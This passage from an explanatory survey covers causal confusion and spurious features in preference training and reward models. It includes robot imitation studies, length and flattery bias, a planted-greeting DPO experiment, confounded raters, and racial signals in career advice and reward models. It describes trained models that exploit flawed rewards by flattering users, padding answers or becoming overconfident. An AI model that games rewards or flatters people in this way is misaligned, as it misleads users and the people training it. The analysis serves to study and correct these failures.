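Penalised training ideally gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β), as described earlier. Suppose two responses differ only in that one flatters the user, and the reward model wrongly adds 0.5 to the reward for flattery. This is a modest prediction error. The model predicts that people will choose the flattering response 62% of the time, but the correct figure is 50% because flattery makes no difference to their choice.

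With β = 0.1, the value in the hotel test, training multiplies the odds of the flattering version by

exp(0.5 / 0.1) = exp(5) ≈ 148

If the original model flattered in 1% of such cases, the trained model does so in 60%. With β = 0.5 the multiplier would be only 2.7, and with β = 0.05 it would be about 22,000. DPO does not prevent this, because its loss is built on the same relation between reward and probability. If a developer has the model always give its top-scoring response, a false reward of any size can determine which of two otherwise equal responses it gives.

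Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, so 148 is a better guide to the direction and scale of the pressure than to the actual change in odds. The multiplier also applies to whatever the reward model gets right, so a true advantage of 0.5 for a correct answer raises its odds by the same factor. But spurious features are often easier to produce. For example, a model can add two hundred words to an answer more easily than it can find the fact the answer lacks.

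This is how Goodhart's law works in preference training. The reward model learned that length goes with quality from responses whose writers were not aiming at its score, and those who knew more had more to write. Once training rewards length, responses get longer for the reward, and length stops being a sign that the writer knew anything. In the notation used for the rental listings, the reward model learned from P(quality | length), but optimisation then sets the length, so the relevant quantity becomes P(quality | do(length)). A false weight does harm when the correlation breaks, and optimising against that weight can break the correlation even if the system stays in the same country with the same users.

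### The brake light and the spoon

Researchers encountered this problem in robotics and driving before they studied it in chatbots. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns from video of a human driver. The video includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking very well from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. On the road, a car that brakes only when the light is on will never begin to brake. The car drives better when the dashboard is hidden, even though the network has less information.

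Their experiments recreated this in simple control tasks and Atari games. In one version, the network also saw the previous action, which appeared in the games as a number in the corner of the screen. In the other, it saw random noise instead, or just the ordinary picture. Both versions used the same demonstrations and the same kind of network. The networks in both versions predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. But the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

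The paper also reprints results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving simulator. A network given the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when driving, it went only a little over half as far as the other network, with about twice as many collisions.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work blamed covariate shift instead of mistaken causes. In covariate shift, a system's own small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The two explanations are compatible, and de Haan and colleagues hold that the change in situations exposes the wrong cause. The 2026 paper considers the problem unsolved under either explanation, because each known case has needed its own fix or a burdensome return to the human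 expert. In the robot controller it studies, copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of further data would remove the shortcut.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem in learning rewards instead of copying actions. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They fitted a reward model to these pairs, trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both robots under both rewards. Where the table gives two numbers together, the first is for the robot trained on the learned reward.

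| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ranked unseen pairs almost perfectly, but the robots that scored highest on them failed at their tasks. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, because nearly all the training movements had approached the mouth from the front. In those movements, going further back was much the same as getting closer to the mouth, and the reward model had learned to reward going further back.

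This result makes the exception in the DPO theorem less reassuring. No true feature was missing, since the robots' inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward, and the labels came from that reward. But the network could combine the inputs in many ways, and the data included few cases that would have distinguished a signed distance from an absolute one. Irrelevant inputs also hurt performance, which improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the reaching task. They also found that accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to how a robot would behave, and in some cases higher accuracy went with worse behaviour. That is the study's most worrying finding for a company that checks its reward model on held-out preferences, though it comes from simulated robots and artificial labels.

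### Whether larger models will infer the true causes

Today's language models encode far more knowledge than those networks did, drawn from training text that includes medical trials, physics textbooks and many explanations of why correlation isn't causation. A large model can produce text explaining that an answer isn't better just because it is long. It may also be able to infer an unrecorded confounder, such as a user's expertise, from the wording of a prompt. Some people expect false patterns to disappear with scale, because a true causal account compresses large and varied data better than a set of shortcuts does.

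Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that this is mathematically impossible. On this view, a system that learns only from observational data can learn only associations, whatever its size, unless somebody supplies causal assumptions. The underlying result is sound, but it proves less than Fokoué claims. Text is an observational record of what people wrote, but that includes the results of experiments and the causal assumptions of experts. A model that has read about the randomised trials of vitamin C doesn't need to rediscover their result from patient records. Fokoué's theorem that predictors using spurious features fail in some environment is also close to true by definition, because Fokoué defines spurious features as those whose link with the outcome changes between environments.

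A model can know what causes quality and still learn a spurious feature, because preference training only trains it to predict the label. A feature that improves the prediction lowers the loss, even if the model could explain that the feature has nothing to do with quality. In the brake-light case, the networks with more information predicted better but acted worse. Some recent robot controllers have a similar problem, although many such controllers start from large pretrained models. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, they tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction they were given.

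How much scale helps probably depends on where the false weight comes from. If it comes from poor measurement, a better model should reduce it. A model that can check the facts in an answer has a smaller v in the formula for the linear reward, so it puts less weight on length. The hotel test doesn't show how much scale reduces this weight, because it used a model with only about a billion parameters.

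A false weight is harder to remove when it comes from unrecorded facts about which users saw which answers. General knowledge may suggest that experts like jargon, but it doesn't show which of last month's users were experts unless their prompts make that clear. Scale doesn't help when the spurious feature itself sways the raters. If raters pick answers because they are flattering, flattery causes the label but not the quality the label should measure, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still give flattery a positive score.

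## Experiments in which the right answer is known

With ordinary preference data, nobody knows exactly how much each feature of a response should count, so it is hard to tell how far a trained model has gone wrong. Researchers can create cases where the right answer is known by adding a feature that they know had no effect on the outcome, or by choosing the true reward and generating the labels from it. They can also withhold part of a randomised experiment from training and use it to check what the model learned. Between them, Loghmani and the team of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried all three approaches on language models in 2025.

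### The Monday greeting

Loghmani used questions and answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a site about university life, where answers posted on a Monday score higher on average than answers posted on a Friday. Better writing probably isn't the reason, because question scores follow the same weekly pattern and rise and fall with the number of views. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer in the data. Nobody who voted had seen those words, so their true effect on the votes was zero.

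The experiment used SmolLM2-Instruct, a small language model with 360 million parameters, and 33,194 short answers, 4,937 of them from Mondays. Loghmani first fine-tuned the model to imitate answers to 5,000 of the questions, then trained it with DPO on 11,886 pairs of answers to other questions, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the chosen one. The models then answered 3,000 new questions.

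| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers, and about one in seven of them began with the greeting, so the jump from 1.1% to 13.7% isn't a mistake about causes. The further rise to 21.2% is harder to justify, because DPO is supposed to teach the model what voters preferred, and voters were indifferent to the greeting.

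The pairs contained only a faint correlation between coming from a Monday and winning. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the question's popularity cancels out. In 1,845 pairs, exactly one answer came from a Monday, and that answer won 958 times, or 51.9%. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so these pairs are weak evidence that Monday answers do better than the answers they are paired with. But DPO fits the split in the training data even if it arose by chance.

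A rough calculation suggests that the split was large enough to matter. In the Bradley-Terry model, winning 958 times and losing 887 times corresponds to a reward advantage of ln(958/887), or 0.077. Loghmani set β to 0.1, so the exact solution of the penalised problem would multiply the odds of the greeting by exp(0.77), or about 2.2, raising its frequency from 13.7% to about 25%. The calculation ignores every other feature of the answers, but its result is close to the 21.2% that Loghmani measured.

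Loghmani reports no control run in which the greeting was added to randomly chosen answers, and DPO can make a phrase more common for reasons unrelated to votes. The last column of the table shows why a control is needed. "Happy" gained 7.5 percentage points and "Monday" only 2.7, and at least 9% of the final model's answers contained the first word without the second, so some of the increase did not come from the planted phrase. The statistical tests also treat 25 runs as independent, although they came from five trainings with five rounds of sampling each. The rise in "Happy" is large enough to remain significant under a stricter test, but the rise in "Monday" might not be.

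### Two qualities that both matter

A greeting is worthless, and a developer who noticed it could delete it. Real preference data more often contain several qualities that all matter and usually come together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a test of this kind from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot responses on qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following (doing what the prompt asked). They defined the true reward as

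r = 1/4 × truthfulness + 3/4 × instruction-following

and generated preference labels from it. They then drew training sets of 15,000 samples with a chosen correlation between the two qualities. The reward model learned from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, produced by the language model Llama-3-8B. Training did not change the embeddings themselves.

They tested the reward models on new pairs like the training pairs and on pairs with a correlation of −0.8, in which the more truthful response was usually worse at following instructions.

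| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation reduced performance by 1.7 percentage points on familiar pairs and 6.7 on reversed ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar pairs would see little wrong.

A hypothetical reward model with the wrong weights can still rank most of the familiar pairs correctly. This model gives the two qualities equal weight instead of one quarter and three quarters. Assuming that the differences between responses follow a bell curve with the same spread for each quality, it ranks 96% of pairs correctly when the correlation is 0.9, because a response that is better on one quality is nearly always better on the other. The training data would therefore barely penalise the wrong weights. When the correlation is −0.8, the model ranks only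 69% of pairs correctly.

Bad training explains only part of the gap between the table's columns. Even the model trained on uncorrelated qualities did 4.8 points worse on the reversed pairs. Those pairs are harder for any model because a response that gains on one quality loses on the other, which leaves the two total rewards close together. The fair measure of the damage is therefore the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%, not the ten-point gap in the bottom row.

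In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63. If differences between responses are correlated to the same degree, the formula for informative pairs given earlier implies that in about 28% of pairs, one response is better on one quality and worse on the other, compared with 14% at a correlation of 0.9. The natural data are therefore less extreme than the experiment's worst case but well within its range. A complete reversal to −0.8 is unlikely in ordinary use, though particular requests can produce one. For example, a chatbot asked for ten references on a subject that has only four cannot both follow the instruction and tell the truth.

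Both qualities determine the reward, so the experiment tests how a reward model divides credit between true causes. It can't show how much credit a feature with no effect on the reward would get. The labels also came from a formula applied to GPT-4's scores rather than from people's choices. A reward model that could adjust its embeddings might tell the two qualities apart more easily, which would make the fall smaller.

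### Raters with different aims

The UltraFeedback test involved a correlation between two qualities of a response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also studied a correlation between raters and the prompts they judged, using public data on helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic collected such data, some crowdworkers asked for help with a task and judged how helpful the responses were. Others tried to provoke harmful responses and judged how harmful they were. The rater's aim is therefore a confounder, because it influenced both the prompt and the choice of response.

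The researchers varied how strongly the type of prompt depended on the rater's aim. At a setting of 1.0, the aim completely determined the type, so raters concerned with harm never judged ordinary requests. The researchers then tested the reward models on mismatched cases, such as a rater concerned with harm judging a request for a recipe.

They compared three designs. The base model is a single network that serves both aims. The multihead model has shared layers, which turn the text into a common representation, followed by a separate output layer, or head, for each aim. The adversarial model keeps the two heads and adds a classifier that predicts the rater's aim from the common representation. Training adjusts the shared layers to make this prediction fail, so that the heads have to rely on features of the text that don't reveal the rater's aim. Statisticians use the same idea to make treated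 and untreated patients more comparable.

| Strength of confounding | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

These figures are accuracies on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. At full confounding (1.0), every design scores within five points of guessing. The adversarial model beats the base model by 4.6 points at 0.8 and 3.0 points at 0.9, but has no advantage at 1.0.

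The reason is probably the lack of overlap. At 0.8 the training data include some mismatched cases, and the adversarial design seems to use them better than the base model, which does almost as badly at 0.8 as at 1.0. At 1.0 there are no mismatched cases, so the type of prompt and the rater's aim are perfectly correlated. Hiding the aim then also hides the type of prompt, which the heads may need in order to judge the response. If no harm-minded rater ever judged an answer about recipes, no architecture can learn from the data what such raters think of those answers.

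The experiment is therefore more useful for understanding the failure than for fixing it. Full confounding is close to what happens when a company gives two groups of raters different tasks. The gains from the adversarial method depended on a record of each rater's aim, which many feedback logs lack, and even the best result in the table still gets almost four in ten choices wrong.

### Headlines with and without their rivals

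Upworthy's A/B tests provide a check based on real people's choices. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) released records of 32,487 of these tests, some of which varied the picture as well as the headline. About 1.5% of views led to a click.

Loghmani kept the 17,682 tests that varied the headline but not the picture, and made two training sets from them. The first contained pairs of headlines from the same test whose click rates differed significantly. The second contained one randomly chosen headline from each test, with its click rate, to imitate the records of a site that gives each story one headline and never runs experiments. Loghmani trained one version of a layer on top of the language model Pythia-12B to pick the winner of each randomised pair, and another to predict the click rate of each single headline. Both versions were then tested on 8,387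 randomised pairs that neither had seen.

The measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which here is roughly the probability that a model scores a randomly drawn winning headline higher than a randomly drawn losing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Training on randomised pairs gave an AUC of 0.82, and training on single records gave 0.74.

The historical records were therefore useful, and Loghmani calls the result encouraging. It is unclear how much of the 0.08 gap comes from the lack of randomisation, because the two training sets also differed in size. The randomised set had 24,842 pairs made from 27,745 headlines, while the historical set had far fewer headlines (the paper gives 7,285 in one place and 8,499 in another). The training tasks differed too, since one version compared headlines and the other predicted a rate. A fairer test would use randomised pairs made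 from only about 7,000 headlines, which might remove part of the gap. Larger models in the Pythia family did better on both kinds of data, but the gap stayed about the same.

The test pairs were also easier than average. The tests Loghmani kept contain at least 130,000 possible pairs of headlines, and fewer than a third of them passed the test for a significant difference. Both AUCs would be lower on the close calls that an editor faces. The imitation also makes historical data look more reliable than it is, because Loghmani chose the surviving headline at random. In a real archive, an editor would have chosen it and perhaps put more effort into stories that were likely to do well anyway.

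Loghmani's results on regularisation have more practical importance than the gap itself. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting accidents of the training data. In this case, training on the single records minimised

average squared error in the click rate + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

so a larger λ forces the weights towards zero. Developers normally choose λ by holding back some data, called a validation set, and picking the value that predicts it best. That procedure chose a λ of 18,000. The best ranking of the randomised pairs came at 50,000.

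Validation favored a worse value of λ because the held-back records shared the confounder. Upworthy's click rates varied from month to month, perhaps because the audience changed, and the monthly averages in the training and validation records had a correlation of 96% to 97%. Loghmani's prompt also gave the model each story's date. A model that has learned which months had high click rates will therefore predict the held-back records better, but this doesn't help it choose between two headlines for the same story. Consistent with this explanation, the model's predictions followed the monthly pattern less closely at the λ that ranked headlines best. Some of the difference may also arise because the best λ for predicting click rates needn't be the best one for ranking headlines, even in data without confounding. In either case, a company with only historical records would have chosen 18,000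 and could not have discovered that 50,000 was better. Loghmani's proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, subtracts the estimated effect of recorded confounders before training.

In describing the monthly pattern, the paper mistakenly dates a surge in traffic to late 2023 and connects it with a US election. The archive covers 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015, so the surge presumably came at the end of 2013, which was not a national election year. Matias and colleagues offer a likelier reason, since by then people were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world.

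The date matters because the randomisation probably failed during that period. In an *Author Correction* (2024), Matias, Munger and colleagues warned that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, may not have assigned visitors at random between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. They suspect that a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, showed everybody one headline for a while, then switched to the next. Two headlines in the same test could have had different audiences, and a difference in clicks might reflect the hour of the day. They advise against using these tests in causal research. Loghmani doesn't mention leaving them out, and the paper's starting total of 32,487 tests includes them.

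Some of the answers treated as correct may therefore be wrong. These errors probably don't change the overall result, because Matias (2024) reports that the teams who had already published causal research on the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and found no material differences. One of those teams had studied 24,333 pairs of headlines, and its results were nearly identical. But none of the teams had compared randomised with historical training data, so Loghmani's comparison still needs to be checked separately.

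### Length bias

Length is the best-studied natural example of a spurious feature. Length bias is a tendency to score a longer response above a shorter one that is at least as good. It can arise in the people who choose between responses or in the reward model trained on their choices, and detecting each requires different evidence.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of people's choices, based on 128,317 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In a statistical model that controls for accuracy, tone, formatting, the type of prompt and the language model that wrote each response, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival (on a logarithmic scale) wins about 60% of the time, and up to 66% on some kinds of prompt. Tastes differ between users, and accuracy matters more than any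 other attribute measured.

A 60% preference for the longer of two otherwise equal answers would have a large effect in training. With β at 0.1, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 58.

Responses treated as "otherwise equal" may still differ in accuracy or completeness. An AI judge scored the accuracy of the responses, and when the researchers sorted its scores into low, middle and high, it agreed with a second judge on 81% of responses. Errors in these scores can make an effect of accuracy look like an effect of length, as in the linear example earlier. A longer answer may also be more complete, which an accuracy score may not capture. Isolating the effect of length requires changing it while holding the content fixed, as Kim, Oh and Lee argue in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026).

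In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, with prompts designed to produce intermediate, good or excellent work. The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have seemed an excellent judge of quality. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the weaker version so that it was longer than the excellent version by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve practising lawyers who had already judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the altered ones.

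They had preferred the excellent version 70.3% of the time. When the weaker version was longer, this fell to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues separate the two influences by supposing that quality adds an amount Q to the excellent version's win rate, and that being longer adds L before the change and subtracts L after it:

50% + Q + L = 70.3%

50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for quality, so about 66% of the original advantage was associated with length. If the two versions were equally long, the excellent one would win 57% of the time.

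With only twelve lawyers, the share that goes with length could be anywhere from about 44% to 94%. In the original comparisons, a larger difference in length did not clearly increase the preference for the better version, which suggests that lawyers responded much more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. Yang and colleagues do not call the whole 66% a bias. The model may have added useful analysis to make a memo longer, in which case the lawyers were right to like it more. Setting the length by design removed the old correlation between length and the quality of the prompt, but it couldn't hold the content fixed.

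Length looks less important in the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, where chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But a small average difference doesn't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length. In the earlier DPO example, training penalised length when winners weren't longer than losers.

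Some reward models penalise extra length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests them on school mathematics, where one can shorten or pad a solution without making it wrong. An older model gave padded solutions higher scores, while some of the best current models overcorrected and gave them lower scores. This test comes closer than the legal one to holding quality fixed, but it covers only a narrow kind of question and uses padding that readers would not want.

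### From planted correlations to natural ones

A planted correlation is good evidence about whether training will use a feature that has no causal effect, but much weaker evidence about how often such features occur in real data or how much harm they do, because the researcher chose both the feature and its strength. Still, the correlations in these experiments were modest. In the Monday experiment, only the greeting was artificial, and the slight tilt in the votes was already in the Stack Exchange data. If a win rate of 51.9% can change how a model opens its answers, the 60% win rate for longer answers in Arena votes should be more than enough to affect how long its answers are.

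The comparison is weaker when it comes to the harm caused by removing a feature. Removing the greeting from every answer loses nothing, but removing the reward for length may also remove some of the reward for thoroughness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that natural spurious features usually carry some information about quality and are correlated with one another, so a model trained not to rely on one may come to rely on another.

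They demonstrated this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. They trained it against an existing reward model, with and without a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended. The model also expressed more confidence and got more of the open-ended factual questions wrong, although its results on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused these changes, which a developer who measured only length would have missed.

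Experiments with planted features rarely have this problem, because the researcher knows which feature is worthless and usually plants only one. With natural data, the developer has to decide how much of a preference for length is deserved before trying to correct it. The lawyers' choices came from an experiment designed to answer that question, and they still leave the deserved share anywhere from less than half to nearly all.

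## Race and occupation: from a pattern in records to unequal treatment

A correlation between race and occupation is harder to deal with than a preference for long answers, because race does predict who has held which jobs, partly for unfair reasons. A system trained on the records can therefore predict accurately on average and still treat people badly.

### How race gets into the records

Several causes link race to occupation in employment records without any difference in ability. Some schools teach programming and others don't. People hear about jobs from friends and relatives, who in a segregated society are mostly of their own race. The records also reflect employers' past choices. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises research by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that interviewers at elite firms favoured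 candidates who shared their leisure activities and cultural references, and described this as "fit". A model trained on those firms' decisions would learn the interviewers' tastes along with anything they noticed about competence.

Text adds a selection problem, because people write about some workers more than others and a language model learns from what they write. If 10% of a city's programmers are Black but only 4% of the programmers profiled in newspapers are, a model trained on those newspapers will learn a share close to 4%. Career websites have gaps too. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, used nearly 100 million online career profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, and note that such data lean heavily towards white-collar work by college graduates.

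Deleting race from the records doesn't remove all the information about it, because names, postcodes and dialect carry much of the same information. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), an essay by Lily Hu, gives the classic example of redlining, in which American companies used postcodes to deny financial services to Black applicants. Dialect is an especially easy proxy for a language model. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gave nine models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. A simple classifier could identify the dialect from a model's internal state as it answered, and was right at least 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The information is therefore available for training to use, though this doesn't prove that the models' answers depend on dialect.

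### A careers assistant rewarded for placements

Suppose a company builds a careers assistant and rewards it based on past placements in software jobs. Applicants of any race get a job 50% of the time if someone inside a firm has referred them, and 10% of the time if not. But 70% of white applicants have referrals, compared with 30% of Black applicants.

| | Placed with a referral | Placed without one | Total placed |
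|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 70% × 50% = 35% | 30% × 10% = 3% | 38% |
| Black applicants | 30% × 50% = 15% | 70% × 10% = 7% | 22% |

If the records include race but not referrals, the most accurate prediction is 38% for every white applicant and 22% for every Black applicant. The model learns a gap of 16 percentage points between the races, although there is no gap within each referral group. Adding more records of the same kind would not remove the 16-point gap.

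These predictions are correct on average for each group but wrong for every individual. A Black applicant with a referral has a 50% chance but gets a score of 22%, while a white applicant without one has a 10% chance but gets a score of 38%.

Now suppose the company deletes the race column but keeps names. If the two groups are the same size and a name indicates race correctly 90% of the time, the placement rate is about 36% for people with typically white names and about 24% for people with typically Black names, and about 13 points of the original 16-point gap remain.

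Training on the score can then widen the gap. Say the assistant at first recommends software to half of its users, and the alternative career earns a reward of 0.3 for everybody. With β at 0.1, under the exact solution of the penalised problem described earlier, the assistant recommends software to 69% of white users and 31% of Black users. The recommendations also affect later records. If fewer Black users apply for software jobs, fewer Black employees will be able to refer the next applicants. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2025) argues that ordinary causal graphs leave out this kind of feedback loop.

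### Why adjusting for referrals is not a neutral repair

The obvious remedy is to record referrals and give them to the model, as the chatbot company did with expertise. The racial signal then disappears, and everyone with a referral scores 50% while everyone without one scores 10%. Based on the available records, these scores are correct for each individual.

The difference between the groups hardly changes, though. The average score is still 38% for white applicants and 22% for Black applicants. After the same training as before, the assistant recommends software to about 65% of white users and 35% of Black users, instead of 69% and 31%. Adjustment mostly changes which people within each group get the recommendation.

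Whether that is acceptable depends partly on why referrals are unequal. If race affects who gets a referral, for example because segregation keeps Black applicants out of the relevant networks, the referral is a mediator of racial disadvantage, and holding it constant hides the disadvantage that passes through it.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped to develop causal graphs, has argued for decades that discrimination is a question about direct and indirect effects. The direct effect of race is the change in the outcome if race changed while each person's referral stayed as it was. The indirect effect is the change if race stayed the same but referrals changed to what they would have been for the other race. Writing m for whether a person has a referral, and starting from the Black applicants, the two effects are

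direct = Σ [P(placed | white, m) − P(placed | Black, m)] × P(m | Black)

indirect = Σ P(placed | Black, m) × [P(m | white) − P(m | Black)]

where Σ adds up the cases with and without a referral. The direct effect is 0.3 × (50% − 50%) + 0.7 × (10% − 10%) = 0. The indirect effect is 50% × 0.4 − 10% × 0.4 = 16 percentage points, which is the whole gap. Reading these sums as causal effects again requires that there are no unobserved confounders. If skilled programmers get more referrals and would have found jobs anyway, for instance, the 40-point advantage of a referral is partly an advantage of skill.

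A rule against direct effects would allow the assistant to use referrals and to produce the 65% and 35%. A rule that also barred indirect effects would forbid this. Rules in between label each causal path from race to the decision as fair or unfair and block only the unfair ones, but no dataset supplies the labels. Lam traces much of the disagreement to what people believe causes group disparities. Those who blame unjust social structures tend to want equal results for groups, while those who stress individual choices tend to want equal treatment of people with equal qualifications.

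Counterfactual fairness is a stricter standard, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, state it as

P(Ŷ_a = o | Z = z, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

Here A is the person's race, Z is what the system observes about them, and Ŷ_a is the output the system would have given if their race had been a. The equation has to hold for every output o and every other race a′, which means the person would have had the same chance of each output if their race had been different. Changing the person's race in this comparison also changes whatever race affects, which may include their referral.

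To apply this to the assistant, assume that the two groups are otherwise alike and that being white never prevents anyone from getting a referral. Then 30% of people would have a referral whatever their race, 40% would have one only if they were white, and 30% would never have one. A counterfactually fair assistant must treat the people in the 40% alike whether they are white or Black. But the company can't identify them from the records, where the white people in this group look like everyone else with a referral and the Black people look like everyone else without one. The company could satisfy the standard by ignoring referrals and giving everybody the overall average of 30%, but it would lose all the information a referral provides about a person's chances.

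These rules all restrict what the assistant may use without addressing what it could change. If a referral really raises the chance of a job from 10% to 50%, the most useful advice for somebody without a referral is how to get one. Giving a referral to everyone who lacks one would also close the gap between the groups. Rewarding the assistant for predicted placement steers it towards suggesting another career instead.

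Demir and colleagues' standard for equal treatment in free text is that two users who differ only in race get the same advice, with the same tone and the same assumptions about their ability, though the wording may differ. This standard is wrong for some requests, such as a question about scholarships for Black engineers. The researchers had one AI model turn prompts from public datasets into 2,582 pairs that differed only in race or gender, and another label the pairs under a policy developed with experts. The second model labeled 1,737 pairs as calling for equivalent responses, 379 as calling for different ones, and the rest as acceptable either way. The researchers acknowledge that these labels involve contestable moral judgments.

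### Whether race can be switched

Direct effects and counterfactual fairness both assume that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race. Hu disputes this, drawing on the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann. On their view, race consists of social practices and institutions that affect a person's schooling, health and work, and is not a surface trait like eye colour. Sending employers the same CV under the names Greg and Jamal therefore doesn't isolate the effect of being Black, because facing extra obstacles to building that CV is part of being Black in the American labour market. Hu adds that if discrimination were merely an irrational reaction to a name, an experiment comparing Katies with Claires might be more interesting, because any difference it found would be strange. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of the social history behind the names.

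Allowing everything downstream of race to change creates a different problem, because the same Black person could then have several possible white counterparts. Jessica Hullman (2023), in a blog post, quotes an example from Hu about Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart, Greg, might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there after an adjustment for the school's racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby after an adjustment for the national gap. Each version of Greg gives a different test of whether an employer treated Jamal fairly, and choosing between them requires a judgment about which effects of race are unfair.

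A reader replied to Hullman's post that an employer who has only a CV learns an applicant's race from the name. For that decision, the name is all the employer can perceive of the applicant's race, and an experimenter can change it. The reply seems right about the question it addresses. Whatever race is, changing a name in a prompt is as well defined as changing the word "affordable" in a rental title, and it can show whether a model reacts to a signal of race.

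The objection still affects what a developer may conclude from such a test. Once the careers assistant has access to referrals, it would give Greg and Jamal the same answer whenever both had a referral or both lacked one. It would therefore pass every test that changed only the name, while recommending software to 65% of white users and 35% of Black users. Another reader gave the example of an employer who bans high-volume hairstyles for everyone. The rule treats any two people with the same hair alike, but it burdens Black employees more.

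### Signals of race in reward models

Several recent studies have changed a signal of race in the input to a reward model while keeping the rest of the text the same. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data, including upvotes from four Reddit forums. They then put a sentence such as "I am black." or "I am white." at the start of a response. The sentence describes the person answering, not the person asking.

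The most detailed results are for Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, trained on votes from a forum for legal advice. When two responses were otherwise identical, the one beginning "I am black." scored higher than the one beginning "I am white." 79% of the time. But a response beginning "I am white." scored higher than the same response without that sentence 91% of the time, so the model had also learned a general preference for these personal openings. When texts are otherwise identical, a tiny difference in score can produce a high win rate, so the size of the effect is better measured by how often it outweighs the content. The model's normal accuracy in picking the response that readers had preferred was 79%. This fell by about 10 percentage points when that response began "I am white." and the other began "I am black.", and rose by 7 when the researchers swapped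 the two sentences.

On preference data from Anthropic, the order was roughly reversed, though the results were noisier. Reward models tended to favour "I am white." or no opening sentence over "I am black." A racial signal can therefore raise or lower a reward model's scores, depending on the data.

Demir and colleagues put race in the prompt instead, which is closer to how a user might mention it. They took prompts for which race or gender should make no difference and had a language model write 16 responses to each. Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used type of reward model, then scored each response twice, once under the original prompt and once under its counterpart. In the race comparison, the same response scored higher under the white prompt 69% of the time, by an average of 0.24 points.

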